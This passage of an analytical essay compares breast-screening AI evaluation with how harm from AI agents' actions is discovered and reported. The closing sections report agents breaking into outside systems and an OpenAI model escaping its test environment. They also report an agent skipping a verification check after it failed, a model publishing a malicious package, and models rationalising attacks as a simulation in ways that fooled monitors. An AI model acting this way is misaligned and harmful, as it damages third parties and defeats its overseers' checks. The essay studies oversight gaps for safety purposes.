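| PRAIM, tagged normal | 262,055 | 45 | 0.17 |
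| MASAI interim analysis, scores 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.20 |
| AITIC, conventional mammograms, scores 1–7 | about 10,800 | 2 | 0.19 |
| AITIC, tomosynthesis, scores 1–7 | about 9,150 | 9 | 0.98 |

The first four rates are close, although they come from four countries and two manufacturers. The small studies add little precision, since the two cancers in the fourth row are compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to 0.67. The tomosynthesis rate is about five times as high. The software may be weaker on these images, or radiologists may see more in them, and eleven cancers are too few to tell how much of the difference is due to chance. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the Spanish researchers want further studies of AI in tomosynthesis. A programme that validated its threshold on conventional mammograms should probably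 not use the same threshold for tomosynthesis.

All five rates are minimums, because they leave out cancers that the radiologists also missed. In MASAI, the single reader knew that the score was low, and knowing this may make people less careful. Radiologists in PRAIM's AI group spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds on those without a tag or warning. They found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 tagged examinations, whereas radiologists in the control group found 0.23. The difference could reflect inattention, although the AI group recalled a slightly larger share of these women (1.2% against 1.1%), which careless readers would be unlikely to do.

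The two PRAIM groups are also hard to compare because the radiologists chose, for each examination, whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it for images tagged normal and switched to their usual software for the rest, so more of the cancers ended up in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this and had to change their analysis to estimate how likely each examination was to end up in the AI group, given its radiologists and its tag. They gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group. After this correction, the AI group's detection rate was 17.6% higher than the control group's. The method can balance the groups only on the factors it includes, although adding age, breast density and screening round did not change the result.

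Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged images in the AI group. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and the recall rate would have been 15% lower instead of 2.5% lower. The detection rate barely changes because the calculation removes only the 20 cancers that radiologists found among the tagged images and keeps the 204 they found after a safety-net warning. As in Córdoba, the overall detection rate combines a gain from one use of the software with a loss from another, which makes the loss hard to see.

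The loss may still be worth accepting. Radiologists read almost 155,000 examinations and recalled 1,905 women to find those 20 cancers, or about 95 women for each cancer. However, the calculation includes no interval cancers, because the two to three years of follow-up needed to reveal them was still to come when the study appeared in January 2025. The follow-up results will also cover several versions of the software, since Vara updated it during the study.

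### Why a paired trial cannot compare interval cancers

Follow-up will not fill this gap in a paired trial such as AITIC, because each woman's mammogram is read under both strategies. If either strategy detects a cancer, doctors treat it, and it can no longer appear as an interval cancer. The remaining interval cancers are those that both strategies missed.

Suppose that 60 women in the trial had an interval cancer. With the AI strategy alone, there would have been between 60 and 84, depending on how many of the 24 cancers that only the standard strategy found would have caused symptoms before the next screen. With the standard strategy alone, there would have been between 60 and 114, because it missed 54 cancers that the AI strategy found. The ranges overlap, and waiting longer cannot narrow them, because the women whose cancers only one strategy found have been treated. The 60 interval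 cancers would lower the measured sensitivity of both strategies but could not change which one had detected more cancers.

But pairing measures detection far more precisely, because differences between women cancel out and only the 78 cancers on which the strategies disagreed affect the comparison. AITIC showed a higher detection rate with fewer than a third of MASAI's participants. It also revealed individual cancers in images that the software would have cleared, which a randomised trial that left those images unread could not do at the time of screening.

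### What removing the readers would add

In the Norwegian evaluation, the lowest-scoring 70% of examinations included 732 cancers, a missed-case rate of 1.03 per 1,000. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, Hovda and colleagues report that 625 of these were interval cancers. Radiologists had found the other 107 at screening, a rate of only 0.15 per 1,000.

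Two radiologists had read every one of these images and the 625 women still developed interval cancers, so the larger figure does not measure the effect of removing the readers. Without the readers, the programme would also have missed the 107 cancers they detected. Hovda and colleagues calculate that its sensitivity would have fallen from 76.7% to 75.3%.

The software clearly erred on some of the 107, including 12 cases in which both radiologists had independently rated the image at least 3 on a five-point scale of suspicion. But the invasive tumours in this group were generally small, with a median diameter of 10 mm, and 17% had the most aggressive grade, compared with 39% of the invasive interval cancers with low scores. Hovda and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the cancers missed by both radiologists and AI grow fast. Many of those cancers may have been invisible at screening,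 but only a review of the old images could show whether they were.

If a programme left these images unread, its registry would record the 625 interval cancers and those of the 107 that caused symptoms within two years, for a rate of between 0.88 and 1.03 per 1,000 cleared examinations. Some of the 107 would instead appear at the next screening round, and some perhaps never. Across the whole programme, interval cancers would rise from 1,812 to at most 1,919, an increase of up to 6%.

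### What the choice of threshold changes

Hovda and colleagues also report results for clearing 50%, 80% and 90% of examinations. Subtracting each count from the next shows how many cancers radiologists found in each band of scores:

| Band of AI scores | Examinations | Cancers that radiologists found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 50% | about 508,600 | 21 | 24,200 |
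| 50% to 70% | about 203,400 | 86 | 2,370 |
| 70% to 80% | about 101,700 | 93 | 1,090 |
| 80% to 90% | about 101,700 | 223 | 460 |
| Highest 10% | about 101,700 | 5,554 | 18 |

A trial of a single policy does not provide this information. If finding one cancer is worth 2,000 readings and every examination takes two, double reading breaks even at one cancer per 1,000 examinations. The band from 70% to 80% is just below that rate and the band from 80% to 90% is well above it, so the threshold should be at about 80%.

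Using the average missed-case rate would lead to a different choice. A programme that cleared 90% of its examinations would miss 423 cancers, or one per 2,160 cleared. This looks acceptable by the same break-even rule, but only because the many very safe examinations dilute the cancers in the last band. An operator who knows only the overall rate can decide whether the policy is tolerable but cannot tell that its threshold is too high.

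The calculation leaves out the harm and cost of unnecessary recalls, and including them would favour clearing more images. The calculation also treats every detected cancer as equally worth finding, though some may be overdiagnosed. Finally, it uses readings by radiologists who worked without AI. Radiologists who know that the software has removed the easy cases might read the remaining ones differently, and researchers cannot measure that effect from old images.

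### Screening without any reader

Other prospective studies also kept human readers. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple* describes GEMINI, a British study in which two people read every mammogram and the AI result was used only to send additional cases to a panel of senior readers. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in the ScreenTrustCAD trial, AI alone detected 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). This result has the same limitation as AITIC's because ScreenTrustCAD was a paired-reader trial, so the women did not depend on the software's decision alone.

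Several Swedish and Danish programmes already use AI in routine screening, and randomised trials are under way in Norway, Australia and the UK, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*. The arrangements described earlier for Denmark's Capital Region and the British trial replace only the second reader. None of this work provides outcomes for women whose mammograms no human read, partly for legal reasons. Lång and colleagues left the final decision to radiologists because the law and ethics of using AI as the only reader were uncertain, and the Spanish researchers also called for studies of the legal and safety questions.

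A trial that left images unread would have to be very large. Suppose the AI cleared the lowest-scoring 70% and interval cancers rose by 6%, the largest increase consistent with the Norwegian data. The trial would need about 1.1 million women to have an 80% chance of showing that the increase was below MASAI's margin of 20%. It would need more than five million to detect the 6% increase itself.

Researchers could reduce this number by scoring everyone first and randomising only the women with low scores, so that high-scoring examinations add no noise. Interval cancers in the low-scoring group would then rise from 0.88 to at most 1.03 per 1,000, and detecting that increase would take about 1.3 million low-scoring examinations. The ten Norwegian breast centres took 18 years to accumulate about half that many.

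## Adjusting a threshold before outcomes arrive

A screening programme that installs new software has to choose a threshold on the first day, years before a registry or a trial can show how many cancers the software misses. Until then, it can watch a proxy measure that is available quickly, such as the share of women the software would call back. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes in detail how the threshold for Google's mammography system was adjusted this way during a trial run in London.

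### Two weeks in London

The software ran at two screening services, with 12 sites in total, from late November 2023 to early February 2024. It gave an opinion on each mammogram, but this did not affect the women's care. In the planned workflow, the software replaces the second of two readers, and a case goes to an arbitration panel if the software recommends recall and the first reader does not. If the software recommends recall more often, more cases are therefore deferred to the panel.

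Kelly and colleagues used examinations from 2016 to set each service's initial threshold, looking for the highest sensitivity the service could tolerate in practice. They reviewed the results after about two weeks, when the software had assessed 3,678 women. Fewer than 30 of these women turned out to have a cancer that the programme found at that screen. Confirming those diagnoses could take up to three months, and the interval cancers would not be known for years.

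The researchers therefore used the recall rate as a proxy and set two limits. The software's recall rate could be at most two percentage points above the first reader's, and the predicted arbitration rate had to stay below 2.5 times the rate with two human readers. Both services were far over the recall limit, so the researchers raised the thresholds:

| | AI recall rate | First reader's recall rate | Gap in percentage points |
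|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1, initial threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% | 7.5 |
| Service 1, new threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% | 2.0 |
| Service 2, initial threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% | 7.0 |
| Service 2, new threshold | 10% | 4.7% | 5.3 |

Service 2 still exceeded the limit by more than three points, which chance cannot explain with 3,726 women in the second period. Service 1 met the limit exactly, but only because the first reader was recalling more women than before. The software's rate of 6.7% would also have been too high if the limit had been based on the earlier human rate of 3.8%. The rise in the human rate may have been due to chance, so a limit tied to that rate can change for reasons unrelated to the software.

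Both limits are maximums, meant to keep the workload down. An arbitration reading takes 132 seconds on average, compared with 25 for an ordinary one. Neither limit sets a minimum number of women the software must recall, so a threshold high enough to flag nobody would have met the recall limit.

Raising the threshold was still reasonable if the software had started to give higher scores but ranked the images as well as before. The evidence supports this, because in both the older data and London, the software had a 0.98 chance of scoring a randomly chosen breast with cancer higher than a randomly chosen one without. But Kelly and colleagues could calculate this only after three months of follow-up, and only for the 73 cancers that the programme itself found.

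### Thresholds that do not travel

The tuning data predated the London test by eight years, and the services had bought new X-ray machines in that time. In Kelly and colleagues' older data, the software recalled 6.3% of women imaged on one Hologic model and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer Hologic model. The human readers had changed too, recalling fewer healthy women than in 2016, especially at service 2, which widened the gap between them and the software. Kelly and colleagues expect that adjusting the threshold can compensate for moderate drift, but that larger changes in the images may require retraining the model.

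A screening service in north-east Scotland had a more extreme version of the problem when researchers ran a different commercial system on its mammograms from 2016 to 2019. At the supplier's preset threshold, the system would have recalled 48.3% of the women, whereas the first human reader had recalled 5.4%. The supplier then set a local threshold using a sample that included 200 confirmed cancers, which gave monthly recall rates between 8.3% and 13.2%. When the service upgraded the software on its X-ray machines, the rate roughly tripled, to between 23.8% and 38.6%, although nobody had changed the AI system. The human reader's recall rate hardly moved, so a change in the women was unlikely to be the cause. According to *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026), the upgrade had altered the sharpness of the images in a way that people could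 barely see.

Separate thresholds for images made before and after the upgrade reduced the overall recall rate to 13.0%. They missed 21 of the 298 screen-detected cancers that the supplier's threshold had flagged, but led to about 16,000 fewer recalls, or roughly 760 fewer for each cancer missed. The Scottish researchers could calculate this ratio because they had the diagnoses, which nobody in London had after two weeks.

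*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies of AI in screening programmes, seven of which used either the vendor's default threshold or one set on outside data. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* concludes that accuracy varies too much between studies for a programme to rely on the average without local validation.

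Validating locally is a lot of work because each machine may need its own validation. Mackenzie and colleagues collected the settings of 498 British mammography systems in 2023 and early 2024. They found seven models, each running between two and seven versions of the manufacturer's software, which makes 36 combinations before counting differences in radiation dose and image processing. If each combination needed 200 confirmed cancers for calibration, as in Scotland, calibrating all of them would take 7,200 cancers, or about 900,000 examinations at a rate of 8 cancers per 1,000. Many of these differences are presumably harmless, but it is hard to tell which without testing them.

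Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tested what separate thresholds achieve. They ran a commercial system, which scores each examination from 0 to 100, on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three types of machine. These included 115 screen-detected cancers and 15 interval cancers diagnosed within a year. First they looked for the best single threshold, then for the best one for each machine:

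| Machine | Flagged at the common threshold of 23 | Cancers missed | Own threshold | Flagged | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 7 of 74 | 37 | 12.9% | 9 of 74 |
| GE | 22.7% | 2 of 21 | 30 | 17.2% | 2 of 21 |
| Philips | 5.0% | 12 of 35 | 16 | 8.4% | 8 of 35 |

More than half of the missed cancers were in images from the Philips machine, which produced only a quarter of all the images. Philips images received much lower scores, with a median of 3, compared with 10 for Siemens and 8 for GE. Someone watching only the share of flagged examinations would therefore have worried about the Siemens and GE machines but not the Philips one. A ceiling like the one in London would have had the same effect.

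A separate threshold helped there, but the software still missed 8 of 35 cancers. Blum and colleagues suspect that its training included too few images from this type of machine, and they suggest that a programme may have to stop using the software on some devices. Their thresholds are also less reliable than they look, because they were chosen and tested on the same few cancers. The team picked the values that maximised the sum of sensitivity and specificity. With one cancer per 173 healthy women, that rule gives one more detected cancer the same weight as 173 false alarms, and a programme might prefer a different trade-off.

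*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to recalibrate without diagnoses. After a change of scanner or image software, the method adjusts the scores so that their distribution matches the one from before. This would have corrected for the Scottish upgrade. But the method keeps the images in the same order, so it cannot help if the software that scores them has become worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue. It could also do harm if scores had risen because more of the women had cancer, since it would then remove a real signal.

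### What the recall rate cannot show

Suppose 0.8% of the women screened have cancer, and the software recalls 5% of all women and detects 90% of the cancers. If it then starts detecting only 50% of the cancers, while its false alarms stay the same, the recall rate falls by 0.8% × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.32 percentage points, from 5% to 4.68%.

In a week with 1,000 women, chance makes the recall rate vary with a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. The collapse in sensitivity lowers the recall rate by less than half of that. To have an 80% chance of noticing it, the programme would need to screen about 36,000 women, which would take 36 weeks. By then the software would have missed about 115 more cancers than it should have.

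Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that nothing else changes. In London, the first readers' recall rates moved by 0.9 and 0.6 percentage points between the two periods, and Kelly and colleagues note that week-to-week variation makes drift hard to detect in screening. If the software's false alarms rose by 0.32 points while its sensitivity collapsed, the recall rate would stay at exactly 5%.

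The number of cancers found is a better proxy. In the same example, it falls from 7.2 to 4.0 per 1,000 women, which a programme could notice after about five weeks of screening. Diagnoses take longer to arrive than recall decisions, though. The German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* allowed at least 200 days because the final documentation of a cancer can take several months, but this is still much faster than waiting for interval cancers. The proxy can mislead if the women's underlying cancer risk changes, and it counts overdiagnosed cancers as successes.

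Few hospitals seem to do either systematically. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States. Most of their AI projects were not yet in full clinical use. The most common check was to go back and compare the software's output with the radiologist's report by hand, and statistical monitoring was much rarer. This comparison cannot reveal cancers that both the software and the radiologist missed, and it cannot be done for images that the software clears without a reader, because they have no radiologist's report.

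### When a proxy can stand in for an outcome

Drug trials have the same difficulty, since a tumour may shrink within months while survival takes years to measure. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for when an early measure, called a surrogate, can replace the true outcome. Weir and Taylor (2022) explain in *Informed decision‐making* that a test for whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test for whether it affects the outcome. For the recall rate to meet this criterion in a deferral system, any new threshold or software version that left the recall rate unchanged would also have to leave the number of missed cancers unchanged.

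Prentice turned this into conditions that researchers can check. Let Z be the treatment (here, the software version or type of machine), S the surrogate (whether the software flags the woman) and T the outcome (whether she has a cancer that the screen missed). Simplified from Prentice's version, which deals with the timing of events, the conditions are:

- The surrogate predicts the outcome: P(T | S) ≠ P(T).
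- Once we know the surrogate, the treatment adds no information about the outcome: P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).
- A treatment that changes the surrogate also changes the average risk of the outcome.

The recall rate weakly predicts missed cancers. *Association between Screening Mammography Recall Rate and Interval Cancers* (Burnside, Vulkan and colleagues, 2018) compared 84 British screening units over three years, covering 5.1 million screens. Units that recalled more women had fewer interval cancers, about one fewer for every 80 to 84 additional recalls. Each additional percentage point in the recall rate went with about 4% fewer interval cancers. The fitted difference in interval cancers between the lowest recall rate in the data (1.64%) and the highest (8.42%) was only about 23%. The relationship was not significant for women aged 55 to 59.

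The requirement that the treatment add no information is clearly not met. Based on Blum and colleagues' counts, the missed-case rate among examinations that the software did not flag at the common threshold was 0.5 per 1,000 on the GE machine, 0.8 on the Siemens and 2.2 on the Philips. The numbers of cancers are small, but chance would rarely produce such an uneven split. The risk for a woman the software did not flag therefore also depends on which machine took the picture.

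The third condition fails at high recall rates. According to *An analysis of screen-detected invasive cancers by grade*, modelling of the English programme suggests that recalling more than about 7% of women at their first screen, or 4% at later ones, finds very few additional cancers, mainly in situ cancers of low or intermediate grade. A programme could cut its recall rate at first screens from 10% to 7% with little change in the number of serious cancers it misses.

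These failures occur because a recall rate mostly measures how cautious a reader is, whereas missed cancers depend on both caution and skill. British radiologists have similar training, so the differences in recall rate between units may largely reflect caution, in which case recalling more women finds more cancers. But a change of machine or software can alter skill. British targets also do not guard against too little caution. RSNA's *Fewer Recalls Associated with Higher Rates of Interval Breast Cancers* (2018) notes that they set a maximum recall rate but that there was no agreed minimum. Burnside and colleagues argue that their results support having a minimum.

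A surrogate can even mislead about whether the outcome got better or worse. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) describes how a treatment can improve the surrogate and worsen the outcome, although better values of the surrogate generally lead to better outcomes. This can happen even in a randomised trial, because unmeasured factors may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. Something similar happened in the Swiss data. In the British units, fewer recalls went with more missed cancers, but when Blum and colleagues gave each machine its own threshold, the share of flagged examinations fell from 18.6% to 12.7% and missed cancers also fell, from 21 to 19. The difference of two cancers could be chance, but the fall in flagged examinations could not, and a rule based on the British relationship would have treated that fall as a sign of more missed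 cancers.

*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. Statisticians now more often collect many trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and examine how well the effect on one predicts the effect on the other. They can then calculate how large an effect on the surrogate must be to imply any effect on the outcome. Screening programmes could do the same with past changes of software and threshold, but only if they had recorded both the recall rate and the interval cancers for each change. The Swedish MASAI trial provides one such pair of measurements. Validating a proxy therefore requires outcome labels, but a programme that had validated one could perhaps use it for similar changes later.

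### Software that changes faster than its outcomes arrive

MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and reported interval cancers in January 2026, almost five years later. Sossavi and colleagues list its software as Transpara version 1.7.0, and the result strictly applies only to that version. Newer versions can behave differently. When researchers ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 of one AI model on the same examinations, the share of screen-detected cancers with the highest score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, while the share of interval cancers with that score barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. Screen-detected cancers are the first to be confirmed, so a programme that judged the update by them would have seen an improvement that did not extend to the cancers its readers miss.

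Suppliers release updates before follow-up results arrive. During the German PRAIM study, which ran for less than 20 months, the supplier updated the software ten times, from version 1.0.5 to 2.6.2. Three of these updates changed the AI models themselves, so each set of models was in use for about five months on average. Eisemann and colleagues expect results on interval cancers after two to three years. If updates continue at the same pace, the supplier will have replaced the models at least four times by then.

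Interval cancers accumulate slowly, so a programme can learn little within those five months. Bennett, Sellars and Moss (2011), in *Interval cancers in the NHS breast cancer screening programme*, found 0.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the first year after a negative screen and 2.9 per 1,000 over three years. If a model clears 100,000 women, spread evenly over five months, the average woman has been followed for two and a half months when its successor arrives, and about 11 of an eventual 290 interval cancers have appeared. The registry will take longer still to record them.

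Late labels are still useful for testing new versions of the AI software on stored images, as the MASAI researchers plan to do. These tests don't account for recent changes in the X-ray machines. An archive with 39 months of follow-up, like the one Kelly and colleagues used for their main results, contains no image less than three years old. Mackenzie and colleagues note that training data will likewise always be a few years behind the equipment in use. They tracked one group of Hologic machines from 2011 to 2024 and found between two and six versions of the manufacturer's software running at any one time.

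In London, Kelly and colleagues therefore had to combine old and new images. They relied on the old images, which had outcomes, to estimate how well the software ranks cancers, and on the new images to estimate how many women it flags. This works as long as the new machines have not changed the ranking, but the Swiss Philips machine apparently had changed it.

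## Which consequences of AI agents' actions are recorded

A cancer that screening missed is usually discovered, because the tumour grows and a doctor reports it. No similar process exposes an AI agent's mistakes. Some show up within seconds, and others only if somebody looks for them. The best-documented cases date from 2026, when the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic found that models they were testing for hacking skill had broken into the systems of outside organisations. The tests ran without the usual safeguards and nobody approved the models' commands, so in effect no action was deferred. The cases therefore show how people learn of harm from unreviewed actions, but they can't be used to judge whether a deferral threshold was in the right place.

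### How soon a label appears

The fastest labels come from automatic checks. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, an agent's command to deploy software failed a pre-check, which gave the command a label almost at once. The agent then retried with an option that skips verification, so the second command got no label. In a hypothetical case, a disputed payment would also be a fairly quick label for an agent that makes purchases.

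A quick label helps only if someone acts on it. California's attorney general alleges that on 20 September an OpenAI model escaped its test environment during a training run and used an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened.

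Other labels take months to arrive. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins by AI models at three organisations, the earliest in April. The company discovered all three on 24 July by searching old transcripts, the records of what its models had written and done. In the most serious case, the model got into a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data.

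Sometimes a victim or bystander sees the harm quickly but does not know where it came from. One of Anthropic's models published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems identified the package as malicious and removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. Anthropic did not learn of the incident until it searched its transcripts.

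Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was in a similar position for several days in July. KQED reports that the company detected an AI agent in its systems and shut it out days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own testing. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI (2026) named its own models as the source on 21 July. If nobody had made the connection, the source would have remained unknown. Other victims may have taken an agent's intrusion for an ordinary hack, and outsiders cannot count these cases.

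Harm that nobody ever notices can't be documented, so this part of the argument is hypothetical. But Anthropic's three break-ins nearly went unnoticed. The company reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic started looking only because of OpenAI's disclosure. If Hugging Face had overlooked its intruder, those organisations might still not know about the break-ins.

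A label can also arrive too late to correct the system it describes. In August, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. The company has not studied this case as closely as the others, partly because the version was old and had been trained quite differently. The label was of little use for correcting that version, though the company could still notify those affected. If the harm is irreversible, even a label that arrives quickly may come too late to prevent it, a problem studied formally in learning theory.

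### What a log offers that a clinic lacks

A screening programme keeps the images and the readers' decisions. Similarly, an AI agent's transcript can contain every command, every response from the computer and the model's stated reasons for each step. Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct much of what an agent did. IBTimes UK reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions from five days in July.

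Developers can also replay a transcript. Anthropic restarted its models from chosen points in the three incidents it studied closely, sometimes after editing the evidence they saw. One model had called off its attack when it realised that the target was real, but it kept attacking in most of the replays, so it may have stopped by chance in the original run. Another model, which had assumed that a real company was part of the exercise, went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A clinic can show a radiologist an old mammogram again, but it cannot repeat the original reading many times and change one detail each time.

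These replays show what an agent would do, but not how its actions affected other people. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, deleted records at the company it attacked. The transcript can show which command it used, but probably only the company can find out whether anyone needed those records. Similarly, a log can confirm that the code branches described earlier were deleted, but it may not show that a colleague lost two weeks of work.

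Someone has to recognise the signs of trouble in a log, even when they are clear. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that by 26 May the models under test had reached the open internet and an internal team had noticed. The intrusion at Hugging Face began about six weeks later. In its August report, OpenAI accepted that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

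People can also misread a log. In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After further analysis, it concluded that the models had acted recklessly and shown bias in interpreting the evidence. Automated monitors can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and they would have missed the PyPI incident because they accepted its reasoning that nothing was real.

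### What developers know about unflagged harm

Developers have published much less about what their monitoring missed than about what it found. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. The search left out a group of transcripts from other runs with internet access, including the one from January. The company found them while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

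Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts from tests, training environments and other sources. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

This is reassuring, but it does not give a missed-case rate. The second stage did not cover the other 472 million or so transcripts, and if one in 10 million of those contained a serious incident, 47 would remain undiscovered. Finding all four known incidents is also weak evidence of high sensitivity. A search that catches only half of all incidents would find all four one time in sixteen, and the designers of this search already knew what the four looked like.

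Anthropic's earlier tests of auto mode, the feature of its coding agent that approves most commands without asking the user, leave a similar gap. The company used 52 real examples to measure how many dangerous commands the system let through. These came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude any action that nobody noticed. Anthropic also ran the system on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, but it used these only to count false alarms and gives no figure for harmful actions among those the system allowed.

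California's complaint against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, alleges that the company publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators about more than 80. The allegations are unproven, and the incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks. OpenAI told CBS News that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). If the complaint is right, anyone relying on public reports would have missed about two thirds of the incidents OpenAI knew of. Both counts would also leave out any incidents OpenAI had not discovered.

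### The European reporting duty

Some governments now require AI companies to report serious incidents, much as Norway requires doctors to report cancers. Under *Article 73* of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days for certain other grave cases. The provider must also investigate the incident, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later inquiries into the cause.

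The duty formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but for now it probably applies to very little. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Those rules will apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit and critical infrastructure, and from August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

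A general-purpose coding agent may not count as high-risk even then. According to National Law Review, the EU did not delay its separate rules for general-purpose models, which include reporting duties for the largest models. These rules are probably more relevant to coding agents than Article 73.

### The Californian reporting duty

California's law, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists what counts:

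- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or loss of control over a model, resulting in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised
- a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in a collection of AI laws.

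The attack on Hugging Face fell outside this definition. A state official told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", the news site Mission Local reports. The public learned of the attack because the companies chose to disclose it. Since an attack in which nobody died did not qualify, deleting a code branch or leaking an access token would hardly qualify either. The law can therefore reveal very little about a deferral system's ordinary errors, even if every developer complies.

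Members of the public can also submit reports through a confidential portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. But the law, as reproduced on the legal research site Counsel Stack, requires the office to review only the developers' reports, and it exempts all the reports from public-records requests. The office's first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027, so the state has not yet produced a count.

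### How these records compare with a cancer registry

Public databases fill some of the gaps. The AI Incident Database, for example, accepts submissions from anyone and can include events below California's threshold. It relies heavily on press reports, however, so it will tend to miss harm that journalists did not report. The table compares these sources with the Norwegian cancer registry as the breast-screening programme uses it.

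| | Cancer registry | EU Article 73 | SB 53 | Public databases | Developers' own logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory notification | Yes | Yes, for high-risk systems | Yes, above a high threshold | No | No |
| Reporter independent of the operator | Yes, hospitals and pathologists | No, the provider reports | Partly, as the public may report too | Often | No |
| Denominator | All women screened | None | None | None | Recorded runs |
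| Link to the original decision | Through a personal number | Provider judges whether its system was the cause | Short description of the incident | Varies | Exact, if the log is complete |
| Fixed follow-up window | 24 months | None | None | None | None |

The logs are strongest on the denominator and the link to the decision, where the legal duties are weakest. Even so, choosing a denominator takes care. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or one in about 23,500. With the January run included, the wider search gives seven in 481 million, or one in about 69 million. The second rate is far lower mainly because most of the added transcripts showed no sign of internet access. To judge a deferral threshold, an operator needs to know how many undeferred actions could have caused the harm, which is harder to establish than how many women attended screening.

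The registry also records harm before anyone links it to a decision, whereas the AI reporting rules require the link first. A doctor who reports a tumour does not need to know whether a screening programme missed it, because registry staff can match the records later. Under Article 73, the provider reports after establishing that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. Under SB 53, the developer's 15 days to report start when it discovers an incident involving one of its own models. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had broken in, but not whose agent it was. Even if the attack had been serious enough for SB 53 to apply, OpenAI's 15 days would not have started until OpenAI linked the attack to one of its models.

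A hypothetical system closer to a cancer registry would collect reports of all serious intrusions and data losses, whatever their cause, with details such as times and network addresses. An independent body could then search developers' logs for matches. The system would still miss harm that victims did not notice. It would also have no equivalent of Norway's personal number, since one agent may use several accounts and many agents may share one.

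Developers are hard to compare because there is no fixed follow-up window. Anthropic reported three break-ins in July and later added a fourth. A week after its first statement, OpenAI added that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the Hugging Face incident. A count of incidents therefore depends on how long and how thoroughly a developer has searched, much as a count of interval cancers depends on the follow-up window. A developer that barely searches its logs can appear to be the safest.

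California may widen its reporting duty, though none of the following proposals is law yet. Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that the state must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend the duty to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). OpenAI also wants a tougher law, as The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The expert panel's recommendations in November included more reporting and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

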